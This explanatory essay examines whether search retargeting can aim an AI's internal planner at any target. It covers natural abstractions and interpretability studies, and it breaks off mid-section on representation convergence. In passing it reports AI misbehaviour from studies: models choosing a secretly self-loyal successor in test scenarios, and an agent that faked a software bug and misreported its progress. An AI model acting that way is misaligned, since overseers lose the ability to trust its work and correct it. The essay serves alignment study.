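# Can Search Retargeting Aim an AI at Any Target, If the Target Must Be One of the Model's Own Concepts?

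## What is search retargeting, and why might it work for any target?

Search retargeting is a proposed way to make a trained AI system pursue a goal that people have chosen. Engineers would find the part of the system that does its planning and edit it to plan towards that goal. John Wentworth proposed the idea in a 2022 post on the web forum LessWrong, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Most methods for AI alignment (the effort to get AI systems to do what people intend) instead reward good behaviour or supply examples of it, in the hope that the system will learn the goal behind the behaviour.

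Part of the appeal of search retargeting is that it seems to work the same way for any goal. The same edit would serve for "do what the user means" and for "make diamonds". But whoever makes the edit has to state the goal in concepts the system already has or can build from those it has, and it is far from obvious which goals can be stated that way.

### Two ways for a goal to go wrong

Programmers create a modern AI model by writing a training objective, which is a rule for scoring the model's outputs, and running an algorithm that adjusts the model's millions or billions of internal numbers to improve the scores. The resulting model may or may not have a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a bottle cap. A cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched through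 possible tools for one that would, but the cap itself does not search for anything. The paper reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it.

"Search" is a process inside a model that takes a goal as input and looks for a plan that achieves it. A phone's route finder does this too, though people built it on purpose. *Searching for Solutions*, a chapter of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, describes an agent that searches its own representation of the world for a way from its current state to one that satisfies its goal. The pieces of that representation are the model's internal concepts, which are structures that stand for something (a wall, a customer, a threatened chess piece) and that the model uses in its predictions or plans.

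If training happens to produce a model with a search inside it, there are two objectives, the one the programmers used for scoring and the one the model's search uses. Nothing guarantees that they match. In a toy example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent moves through mazes and earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the trained agent may head for a door or, just as competently, for the red objects.

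Inner alignment is the problem of getting the model's own objective to match the training objective, and the agent that chases red objects has failed at it. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing an objective that is good to pursue in the first place. If the programmers wanted the agent to leave the building, and the building has cupboards, an agent that seeks doors as trained may end up in a cupboard despite perfect inner alignment.

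### The 2022 proposal

Wentworth started from a complaint that other researchers would describe an elaborate training scheme, then add that it would work much better with great interpretability tools. Such tools would let people read what a network's internal numbers stand for. He argued that if they existed, people could use them to align the model directly and drop the scheme.

He makes two assumptions. The first is some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many kinds of mind, including human minds, come to use roughly the same high-level concepts. He infers that the AI ends up with an internal concept of human values, corrigibility (a disposition to accept correction and shutdown), what the user intends, imitating humans, or some other suitable target. The second assumption, which comes from an argument by Hubinger and colleagues, is that training produces a general-purpose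 search inside the model that can accept many different goals.

Given both, the procedure has three steps:

1. Find the model's internal concept for the chosen target.
2. Find the model's search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that it aims at that concept.

The last step needs care because a capable search calls itself. To plan a journey, a planner breaks it into legs and searches for a route for each, so many small searches may be running at once, each with its own goal. In the comments under the post, Wentworth explained that he wants to fix only the outermost call's goal, which all the other calls serve. If the inner calls' goals were fixed too, the model could not solve subproblems on the way to the chosen target.

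Wentworth claims that search retargeting "completely and totally eliminates the inner alignment problem". He reasons that inner misalignment is a mismatch between the goal people trained for and the goal the search ended up with, which can't arise if people write the search's goal themselves. Outer alignment stays unsolved, as he says. For Hubinger and colleagues, outer alignment concerns the scoring rule used in training, but with retargeting it concerns the target written into the search, and a badly chosen target does the damage that a badly chosen scoring rule would have done.

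He does not think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a target slightly off the right one would be fatal, and he would like a target that fails gracefully. He also worries that the model's concepts may change as it learns, and that the target may then stop working. Finally, either assumption, natural abstraction or retargetable search, could be false. He partly answers this last worry by noting that many rival schemes would also fail without natural abstraction, and that a model without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous.

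The reason to expect a search to accept any target predates the proposal. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, compares two designs for an automated taxi. A reflex taxi follows fixed rules about when to turn and when to go straight, which work for only one destination and must all be replaced for a new one. A goal-based taxi has a model of the roads and a separate entry for the destination, so changing that entry is enough to send it elsewhere. Russell and Norvig make a similar point about agents that score outcomes numerically, by their utility, and say that one general-purpose algorithm can work with any set of scores.

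Russell and Norvig describe agents that people design, and training might not produce the same separation between planner and goal. In the comments, Wentworth gave two reasons to think it might. First, a search that solves subproblems has to accept a new goal each time it calls itself, so the usefulness of subproblems is a reason to expect a search that accepts many goals. Second, people seem to have such a search. He listed jobs that an acquaintance had done over a couple of years, including resolving neighbours' complaints at a party, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The same person could apply the same problem-solving ability to all of them.

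Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought in the same thread that the systems people will care about probably do not work by retargetable search. Part of his reason was that little is known about how intelligence works, and retargetable search is a very specific claim about it. *Searching for Search*, another 2022 forum post, questioned the term "search" itself, because the range of possible search algorithms looked much wider than the usual examples and it was unclear which of them a neural network would learn.

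### A planner on a grid

A small example shows what the proposal relies on. A robot starts at (1, 1) on a five-by-five grid, where each square is named by its column and row. A wall fills column 3 except for a gap at the top square, (3, 5). The planner has three inputs: the map, the robot's position and a goal square.

The planner spreads outwards from the robot, marking every open square one step away, then those two steps away, then three, until it marks the goal square. It then traces the marks backwards to get a route. With the goal at (5, 1), the robot has to climb to the gap, pass through and come down on the other side, which takes 12 steps. With the goal at (2, 4), the route takes 4. The spreading rule is the same in both cases, and the planner uses the goal only to test whether it has arrived.

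Now suppose this planner came out of training, so nobody has labelled its parts. An engineer with good tools would follow a small-scale version of Wentworth's three steps: look for the two internal numbers that always match the robot's destination, check that the spreading process reads them, and overwrite them.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did something close to this with a real network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They studied a network of 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the old corner, as in the red-door problem. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers, and 11 of these channels visibly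 tracked where the cheese was. The researchers set one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to a large positive value at a spot they chose. Without any retraining, the agent often went there and ignored the real cheese.

The researchers could steer the agent only partially and could not send it to arbitrary squares. They measured how probable each step along the path to a chosen square became, averaged over all the squares of 13 × 13 mazes from which they had removed the cheese. Editing one channel gave 0.647 and editing all eleven gave 0.695. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so the network must have had other cheese-seeking machinery they had not found. They also did not show that the network plans by search, so their result is better evidence that a trained network can contain a goal that people can find and overwrite than that a search process uses that goal. Every target they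 tried was also a location in the maze, the kind of thing those channels already represented.

The grid planner cannot be retargeted to find the square a visitor would like best. Its search still works as well as before, but it has variables for walls, the robot's position and a goal square, and none for visitors or what they like, so the request cannot be expressed in its variables.

Someone could ask the visitor, learn that she likes (5, 1), and type that in. The robot would go to the right square, but only because a person had translated "what she likes" into coordinates. If she changed her mind, the robot would still go to (5, 1). The third edition of Poole and Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives a practical example, a route planner that may not direct users to where they want to go if it misinterprets their intentions, however good its routes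 are.

The planner can still handle some requests that have no variable of their own. "A square with no wall beside it" is not one of its inputs, but a programmer could write a test for it using the map. Walls and positions alone aren't enough to define "the square a visitor would like best." A planner whose predictions depended on what visitors do might contain something closer to liking, and the robot's engineers would then have to find out how close.

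*My decomposition of the alignment problem*, a 2024 forum post, divides an AI into a world model, a general-purpose search module that takes a goal and returns a plan, and a targeting process that maps variables in the world model to the search's goal. On the grid, the first two work, but the visitor's request fails at the targeting process because the world model has no variable to map.

### Three meanings of "target-agnostic"

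People who call search retargeting "target-agnostic" may mean any of three things, and the grid planner pulls them apart.

They may mean that the same procedure works for any target. Sending the robot to (5, 1) takes the same operation on the same two numbers as sending it to (2, 4). Wentworth does claim this. In his first step, the engineer finds the concept for "whatever alignment target we want to use", and Wentworth lists values, corrigibility, user intention and human mimicry in brackets as if they were interchangeable. The two later steps are the same whichever one the engineer picks.

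Wentworth does not make the stronger claim that people can aim the search at any target, and the grid planner is a counterexample to that claim once the visitor comes in. He assumes that the model has a concept for human values, corrigibility, user intention, *or* some other suitable target, so one usable concept is enough and the others may not exist. He thinks finding the target will probably be less like picking a concept from a list and more like writing the target in the model's own concept-language, and that it will take empirical work to learn which targets are easy to express there. He guessed that "user intention" and "human mimicry" are more likely to be expressible than "human values".

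Search retargeting might also be neutral about timing, meaning that engineers can choose the target after they build the system. The grid's engineers could finish the planner, locate its goal numbers, and choose a destination on the morning they switch it on. They could choose the visitor's favourite square that late only if someone had given the planner a model of visitors while building it. Wentworth never says outright that the choice can wait, but he invites that reading by treating the choice of target as a problem left over once inner alignment is solved, and by recommending the method as a starting point for thinking about what remains.

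Other remarks by Wentworth limit how long engineers could wait to choose a target. He expects that they would have to retarget the search regularly during training, while it is only partly formed, to keep a misaligned system from appearing. They would therefore need at least a provisional target early on. A commenter under the post, who wanted to use the same method on systems with hand-built search, pointed out that a system early in training has not yet learned the concepts its makers want it to pursue. By the time of *The Plan − 2023 Version*, one of Wentworth's yearly strategy statements, his plan was to look through the model's internal concepts for a good target and only then retarget the search.

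## Can a search be pointed at something the model has no single concept for?

Wentworth's first step is to find the model's internal concept for the target. The model might already have a concept that matches "what the user intends", which the engineer could then select. If no concept matches, the engineer would have to build the target from concepts the model does have, as the grid's programmer could build "a square with no wall beside it" from the map.

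Wentworth expects the second job, writing the target in the model's concept-language, to be necessary. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he counted it among the details that seemed relatively straightforward, but in the comments he agreed that most of the alignment work would lie in specifying the problem for the search to solve. The difficulty of writing the target depends partly on how long the description has to be.

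### How long is the description?

Suppose the target is only that at least one human stays alive. If the model has a concept of a human, the engineer needs to do little more than refer to it. If the model lacks that concept but has concepts for feathers and for walking on two legs, the engineer might borrow the definition that legend credits to Plato and ask for at least one living featherless biped. A plucked chicken meets that condition, as Diogenes supposedly pointed out by bringing one to Plato's school. The engineer could add "and is not a chicken", but a plucked turkey would still meet the condition.

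A target's description length is the number of bits, or yes-or-no choices, needed to specify it using the model's concepts. Picking one concept out of a million takes about 20 bits, because 20 yes-or-no choices can distinguish 2^20 items, just over a million. So "human" takes about 20 bits in a model that has the concept. "Featherless biped, not a chicken" takes about 60 for its three concepts, plus a few for the "not" and the "and". A target that needs fifty references to concepts takes about 1,000.

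The description is easy to store, since a thousand bits is 125 bytes, less than a text message, but getting all of it right is harder. If the engineer gets each of the fifty clauses right 99% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^50, or about 60%.

| References in the target | Approximate bits | Chance all are right, at 99% each | Chance all are right, at 99.9% each |
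|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 60 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 1,000 | about 60% | 95% |
| 200 | 4,000 | 13% | 82% |

The million concepts and the 99% are invented for illustration, and real mistakes would not be independent. An engineer who has misread the model's concept of "alive" will get every clause that uses it wrong. Clustered mistakes like these make a fully correct description more likely than it is in the table, but they also make the incorrect descriptions worse.

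The table also understates the problem by treating a wrong clause as a random error. A search looks for a plan that meets the condition as written, and an easy plan will do. Keeping a plucked chicken alive may be much easier than keeping a person alive, so a capable search would tend to find the gap in the definition even if the engineer thought it was too silly to matter.

The length of the description depends as much on the model as on the target. A target that takes 20 bits to describe in one model could take hundreds in another that has no concept of "human" and has to define it using concepts like legs and feathers. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, most things people have a word for should have short descriptions.

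### Teaching the missing concept first

Engineers could avoid a long description by training the model until it has the missing concept, then referring to that concept. Another reason to train the model further comes from an objection to plain retargeting, which is that a model learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires.

A health insurer might train a model to predict future claims. The model's concept of "recovered" may cover everyone who has stopped claiming, including patients who died, because the difference never affects its predictions. If engineers aimed a planner at that concept, the planner would treat a cured patient and a dead one as equally good results. Even if the engineers know exactly what they mean by "recovered", retargeting the search doesn't change the model's concept, so the target is only as precise as that concept.

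The reply is that the engineers could refine the concept. They could train the insurer's model on what happened to patients after their claims stopped, until it could distinguish the two groups. Wentworth already expects them to retarget the search during training, and they could reward progress towards the target each time, so that training keeps refining the concept.

This reply depends on good training data, because engineers who train on a poor proxy for what they mean will sharpen the wrong concept. It also gives up some of the benefit of retargeting, since writing the search's goal by hand doesn't correct a mismatch between the concept people tried to teach and the one the model learned. For example, a model taught the concept "door" with the red-door mazes of Hubinger and colleagues might instead learn a concept of red things, and a search aimed perfectly at that concept would pursue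 those.

### New words for a frozen model

Several groups have tried to expand what a model can represent or refer to, though not to retarget a search. One approach is to teach it new words, which models don't easily pick up by themselves. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which machine translation performance nearly halved on average when they replaced a single word with a newly coined near-synonym.

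*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), a position paper by John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, proposes a way to teach such words. A language model first turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add a new word to the vocabulary, use it in ordinary prompts, and train only its embedding on examples of what it should mean. Because the rest of the model is unchanged, it gives the same output as before whenever the new word is absent.

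In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, with seven simple concepts, including single-sentence answers, flattery and wrong answers. For each concept, they had a stronger model write answers that fitted it, and built 2,100 training examples whose prompts ended with "Give me a ... answer", with the new word in the gap.

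They then tried the words on 100 new questions and measured how far each one moved Gemma from its normal behaviour towards the behaviour in the examples. Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2. With the new word, answers averaged about two sentences, which closed 98% of that gap. The average across the seven concepts was 92%, and the weakest word, for long answers, closed 36%.

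The researchers also asked Gemma what the new words meant, then used its replies in place of the words. Gemma's first synonym closed 25% of the gap on average, and its best synonym closed 39%. A longer description, which a larger Google model wrote from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83%, slightly less than the new words themselves. This is roughly the pattern that the description-length argument predicts, though people could easily have described these concepts themselves. For answers that use the word "like" a lot, the description closed only 32% of the gap, when "use the word 'like' a lot" would have been a good description.

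Gemma offered a stranger synonym, "lack", for the word that meant single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request to Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different Google model that had never trained on the new word, cut the median from 37 sentences to 4. An engineer who found "lack" in a target written in a model's concept-language would probably not guess that it meant "brief". The 99% in the table depends on people being able to tell what each reference means to the model, and here a common English word had a meaning to two models that it doesn't have to people.

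Combining concepts was harder than using them one at a time. Hewitt and colleagues trained three words jointly: one for short answers, one for answers with more numbers, and one for answers with a higher probability under a Gemini model than a reference answer. Then they asked for every combination.

| Concept | Success when asked for alone | Success when asked for with the other two |
|---|---|---|
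| Short | 74% | 39% |
| Numerical | 97% | 47% |
| More probable to Gemini | 67% | 67% |

The combined score for all three concepts was 0.48, compared with 0.39 when the researchers put five examples in the prompt instead of using new words. They had picked concepts that conflict (a shorter answer has less room for numbers), so some of the drop from combining them would not appear with compatible concepts. But the conditions in a target such as "do what the user means, but stay open to correction" can also conflict.

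Neologism learning is evidence that training can automatically find a short reference for something that would otherwise take a paragraph to describe. It does not show that a model can gain a concept it lacked, because the rest of the network stays frozen and the new word can only draw on what the network could already do. The information still has to be supplied. The researchers used 2,100 examples instead of a long description, and a flaw in those examples would have carried over to the word. The new words also changed the style of answers, which is different from setting the goal of a planning process.

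### Changing what the model reads

To give a model a concept it lacks, training has to change the network itself. One obvious way to do this is through the text a language model first learns from. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether stories and articles about AI in that text affect how the model behaves when told it is an AI assistant.

The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). One model was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI. The third and fourth were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in the third model's data and well in the fourth's. These documents included news reports, research papers, textbook chapters and film plots, and they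 explained why the AI had not done the opposite.

The test used 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its own successor can make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. On questions whose scenarios had matching documents, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time and the model with good examples 9%. The researchers wrote no documents for another 1,503 questions, to see whether the effect would carry over, and there the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing discussion of AI helped less, with rates of 31% on the first set and 22% on the second.

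The effect also persisted after the later training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant. After both models had this training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time and the model with good examples chose it 9% of the time. Average scores on seven capability tests fell by at most 4 percentage points. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the documents only in the last tenth of the initial training, so developers could choose the material fairly late.

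Tice and colleagues measured which option the models chose and did not look inside them for a concept of an aligned AI, so their results give little evidence about the models' concepts. The ordinary model had read plenty about AI and may already have had such a concept. If so, the documents mainly changed what it predicted an AI assistant would do. One of their extra experiments is more suggestive. Removing most AI discussion and then adding the good examples gave about the same result as adding the examples to ordinary text. The model apparently didn't need the web's existing discussion of AI to learn from the documents, although the filtering had left basic facts about AI in place.

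Before the later training, the model that read about badly behaved AIs did slightly worse than the ordinary model on the questions with matching documents, at 51% against 45%. Surprisingly, it did better than the ordinary model after that training. Tice and colleagues suggest that more early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. If they are right, teaching a model about something can make it easier to aim the model at that thing, or away from it, later. But this is a tentative explanation of one result, and the later training adjusted behaviour in general rather than editing a goal.

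### Is there a concept-language to write in?

So far the "concept-language" has been a figure of speech. In the thread under Wentworth's post, Shah granted that a learned program might plausibly have the recursive search Wentworth described, but he was unsure where its concepts would be and thought this might cause problems for retargeting. Researchers have started to answer the question of where concepts are located in language models. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) is a public summary of a longer paper by its researchers, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

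The researchers start with the model's internal state partway through processing a prompt. For each token in the vocabulary, they find the direction in which a small change to that state would make the model more likely, on average over a thousand prompts, to produce that token now or later. They call the method the Jacobian lens because it averages Jacobians, which are tables of derivatives. To read the state, they list the words whose directions score highest. To write to it, they swap the amounts of two words' directions and leave the rest unchanged.

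Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer became 6. Over 50 questions with a similar unspoken middle step, this kind of swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

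They also tested whether one edit would work across many uses of a concept. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a wider test on countries, months, animals and number words, swaps gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Failures were more common when the original concept was only weakly present, perhaps because the model's own version of the concept didn't match any single token.

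The closest case to a goal was a rhyme. Sonnet 4.5 completed "The soldier marched into the night" with a line ending in "the coming fight", and "fight" appeared in the lens before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers swapped it for "light", the model wrote "morning light", so changing the planned ending also changed the word before it. One rhyme is weak evidence for a general search, but it is an example of a model choosing earlier steps to suit a goal that people had replaced. In the maze experiment by Mini and colleagues, the only possible goals were locations, while the lens covers every single-token word in the vocabulary.

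But it has serious limits as a language for writing targets. A swap that works 70% of the time is far less reliable than the 99% in the table, and three such independent swaps would all work only about a third of the time. Its capacity is also small. The researchers estimate that about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once, and together they account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's internal state. When Sonnet read a list of unrelated words, only about six of those it had read were present at any point. A target with fifty references would not fit all at once, so it would have to be stored elsewhere or in pieces.

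The lens can also show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all present, but not how the model relates them. This is a serious problem for the chicken definition, because "featherless", "biped" and "chicken" would all be active whether the target was a featherless biped that is a chicken or one that isn't. There may be a direction for "not", but the results don't show how to attach it to the right word. When the researchers told models to ignore a concept while copying out an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared in the lens more often than when they hadn't mentioned it. They have a first method for phrases of several tokens, which would expand the lens's vocabulary. They also think it plausible that the model binds its concepts together in some richer way that the lens can't show.

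Another option is to write the target in English, which has a grammar, and let training translate it. The same researchers tried something like this with Claude Haiku 4.5. They interrupted it partway through thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections written to follow Anthropic's published principles for its models. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. On 27 transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug and had to report its progress, the average dishonesty score, where 1 means presenting the fake as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more active inside the model. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words, the score rose to 0.22, while the same removal left the original model at 0.25.

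So training can get a model to use chosen concepts without anyone writing them in by hand, and on this test most of the improvement depended on those concepts. On a second test, which used role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive, removing the words undid only part of the gain, so some of what the model had learned was somewhere the researchers had not identified. Haiku already had directions for "ethical" and "honestly" before the training, so the training changed when Haiku used those concepts and is not evidence that it acquired new ones.

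## Do models form the same concepts as people?

Claude Haiku 4.5 learned the words "ethical" and "honestly" from text that people wrote, so it is no surprise that it has concepts under those names. Its concept of "honest" may still differ from an engineer's, though Wentworth expects the two to be close because of the natural abstraction hypothesis.

### The hypothesis in three parts

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems a short summary contains all the information relevant to things far away. For example, an engineer who wants to predict the rest of a gearbox needs to know only a gear's angle, not the positions of all its atoms. The second, convergence, is that many kinds of mind learn and use roughly the same summaries. The third, human-compatibility, is that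 these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.

Search retargeting depends on all three. The gear may have a convenient angle, but if an AI keeps track of the gearbox in some other way that predicts equally well, an engineer who looks inside the AI for "gear" may find nothing to select.

Wentworth wrote that the hypothesis needed empirical tests and that nobody yet had the tools for them. He hoped to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the abstractions in any environment and display them in a standard form. People could then run it on the real world and check whether the abstractions it found included trees and cars.

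He also argued from how children learn words. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, he pointed out that a baby can learn "apple" from one or two examples. To see why this is odd, take pictures with only 20 pixels, each black or white. There are about a million such pictures, and a rule for "apple" has to give a yes or no for each, so there are 2 to the power of about a million possible rules. Each labelled picture eliminates half the remaining rules, so a learner with no other help would need about a million labelled pictures to find the right one. Babies learn from far larger pictures with far fewer labels, so they must already have a short list of likely concepts when they hear the word.

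This is good evidence that children have roughly the same list as the adults who teach them. It is weaker evidence about AI, because children could share the list because their brains are like adults' brains. Wentworth thinks the list comes from the structure of the world, in which case a neural network could find it too.

### A box of gas

A gas is the clearest case of the world determining which concepts an observer forms. Gas molecules behave roughly like balls bouncing around a closed box without losing energy. If an observer measures the position and speed of every ball with a tiny error, each collision enlarges that error, because a small error about where two balls meet becomes a larger error about the directions in which they leave. If each collision multiplied the error by ten, an error of one part in 10^20 would grow as large as the measured quantity after twenty collisions, and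 molecules in ordinary air collide billions of times a second.

After that, the measurements don't help predict where any particular ball will be. But collisions don't change the total energy, the number of balls or the volume of the box, so the observer still knows all three, which are enough to predict the pressure on the walls.

Being cleverer doesn't help much. If errors grew at the same rate, an observer whose measurements were a billion times more precise could predict only nine more collisions. *The Plan* quotes another researcher's argument that only someone with nearly perfect knowledge of the starting state, and enough computing power to simulate the whole history, could say how fast molecule 57 is moving. Everyone else, whether a person or a superintelligence, has to use the same statistical distribution of speeds, which the average energy determines. So both have a reason to think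 about a gas in terms of its energy, volume and number of molecules, however differently their minds work.

Margot Stakenborg (2026), in *An Ontology of Representations*, disputes even this case. One of her objections concerns entropy, which depends on how many arrangements of the molecules look the same from outside. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so there are infinitely many arrangements, and a physicist has to group them into cells before counting. Nothing in the physics determines the size of the cells. Observers could choose different cells and end up with different large-scale variables, so she concludes that a gas has no ready-made summary.

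Her objection is stronger against entropy than against Wentworth's three quantities, since a closed box has the same total energy however anyone divides up the arrangements of its molecules. But she is right that the observer's situation matters. Energy, number and volume are a good summary for an observer who deals with the gas from a distance or after a long time. A creature that lived among the molecules and reacted within one or two collisions would need to know about individual molecules. An AI that works at a human scale on human tasks has the same reasons as people to use the summaries people use, but an AI that designs molecules may also need others.

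### When one model's concept must be in another's

Physicists already know which quantities persist in a gas. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) tried to find general conditions under which a concept in one model must also be recoverable from another.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity in the agent's model that the agent does not observe directly, such as a coin's bias. A latent variable Λ is "natural" over X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions.

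The first is mediation. Once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The second is redundancy. Either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so that for some functions f₁ and f₂:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Temperature approximately meets both conditions for two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium. You can work out the temperature from either chunk, and once you know it, you can learn nothing more about one chunk from the details of the other.

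If Alice's variable is natural, the theorem guarantees that it is a function of any variable of Bob's that satisfies mediation. The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Given the value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Alice can work out her variable from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and she gets the same answer both times. But two independent quantities are certain to match only if neither varies. So for each value of Bob's variable, Alice's has only one value, which makes hers a function of his.

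Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob is allowed to use X₁ as his latent variable, because someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about X₂ from X₁. The guarantee must hold for any latent variable Bob is allowed to use, so Alice's variable must be computable from X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's variable must be computable from X₂ as well, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents use natural latents, each can compute the other's.

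### Two thousand flips of a coin

Real variables rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. In their worked example, Carol has a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The coin's bias satisfies mediation exactly, because once someone knows the bias, the first batch of flips doesn't help them predict the second. Carol's record of the more common side satisfies redundancy approximately, because she would usually have written down the same side from either batch. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time gives about 700 heads per batch and almost never fewer than 500, but a fair coin may well favour heads in one batch and tails in the other.

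A batch of 1,000 flips measures a coin's bias to within about 0.03, so the error comes mainly from coins with a bias between about 0.47 and 0.53, which are 6% of all coins. For these coins, the second batch leaves nearly one bit of doubt about what Carol wrote down after the first. Averaged over all coins, the error should be about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058.

The theorem's bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, so the bias determines Carol's record to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. If Bob's model contains the bias and Alice has only the concept "the side this coin favours", her concept can be recovered from his model with almost no loss.

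The translation doesn't work in the other direction, as comparing three possible variables makes clear:

| Variable | Does it explain the whole link between the batches? | Does either batch reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Yes | Approximately, to within about 0.03 |
| The side the coin favours | No: 900 heads in one batch suggests about 900 in the other, not just more than 500 | Nearly always |
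| All 1,000 flips of the first batch | Yes, trivially | No, only the first does |

Suppose Alice is an engineer and Bob is an AI model. If the engineer's concept is a natural latent, some function will extract it from the model's variables. But the model may be like Bob when he keeps all 1,000 flips, with the concept spread across everything it stores. The theorem doesn't limit how complicated the function can be, and anyone who wants to use the concept as a target has to find that function and write it down.

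The guarantee also assumes that the two agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, although they may disagree about other things. An AI that predicts better than people will break this assumption wherever its predictions are better, which is where people are most likely to want its help. The agents must also agree on how to divide the world into parts. If the parts were single flips, for example, the coin's bias would fail the redundancy condition badly, because one flip reveals very little about it. Wentworth and Lorell get much better bounds for a die by treating 1,000 rolls as two batches of 500.

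Sometimes no natural latent exists. An exact natural latent requires a fact that can be determined from either of two parts alone, and the parts must be independent once that fact is known. Tall parents tend to have tall children, but nobody can name an interesting quantity that can be computed from either the parent's height alone or the child's.

Even if natural latents exist, the theorem doesn't prove that a mind will use them. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth said his mathematics didn't yet address which agents converge. He added that good performance alone wouldn't force them to, because a system could encrypt its input, work on what looks like noise, and decrypt the result. The 2025 paper gives an informal reason to expect convergence anyway. A natural latent contains the least information of any variable that explains the link between two parts, so a system that must pass its information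 through a limited channel will tend to use it.

A 2023 review, *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*, formalised several of Wentworth's earlier proofs but criticised the programme's progress and its relevance to alignment. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on the programme. Most of the evidence on trained networks comes from people who were studying something else.

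### Do different networks agree with each other?

Much of the current debate started with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), in which Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on one statistical model of reality as they grow and train on more varied data. They named this model after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. They argued that networks converge because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

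A network represents each input as a list of numbers. Researchers can't compare the lists from two networks directly, because the fifth number in one has nothing to do with the fifth number in the other, so they compare which inputs each network treats as similar. Huh and colleagues did this with captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures closest to it in a vision model and the ten captions closest to its own caption in a language model. The score is the average share of those ten pictures whose captions are also among the ten closest captions.

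Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more alike. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models better, despite training only on text. But the highest score was 0.16 out of 1, meaning that an average of 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched. With 1,024 pictures, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 reflected strong agreement plus noise or poor agreement.

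They also reported that the distances between colour words in language models closely followed how different the colours look to people, and that the match improved as the models got larger.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the reported convergence came from the way researchers measured it. Some similarity scores rise when networks use longer lists of numbers, even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report only the best match. Two 10-layer networks give 100 comparisons and two 100-layer networks give 10,000, so the larger pair is more likely to produce a good match by chance.

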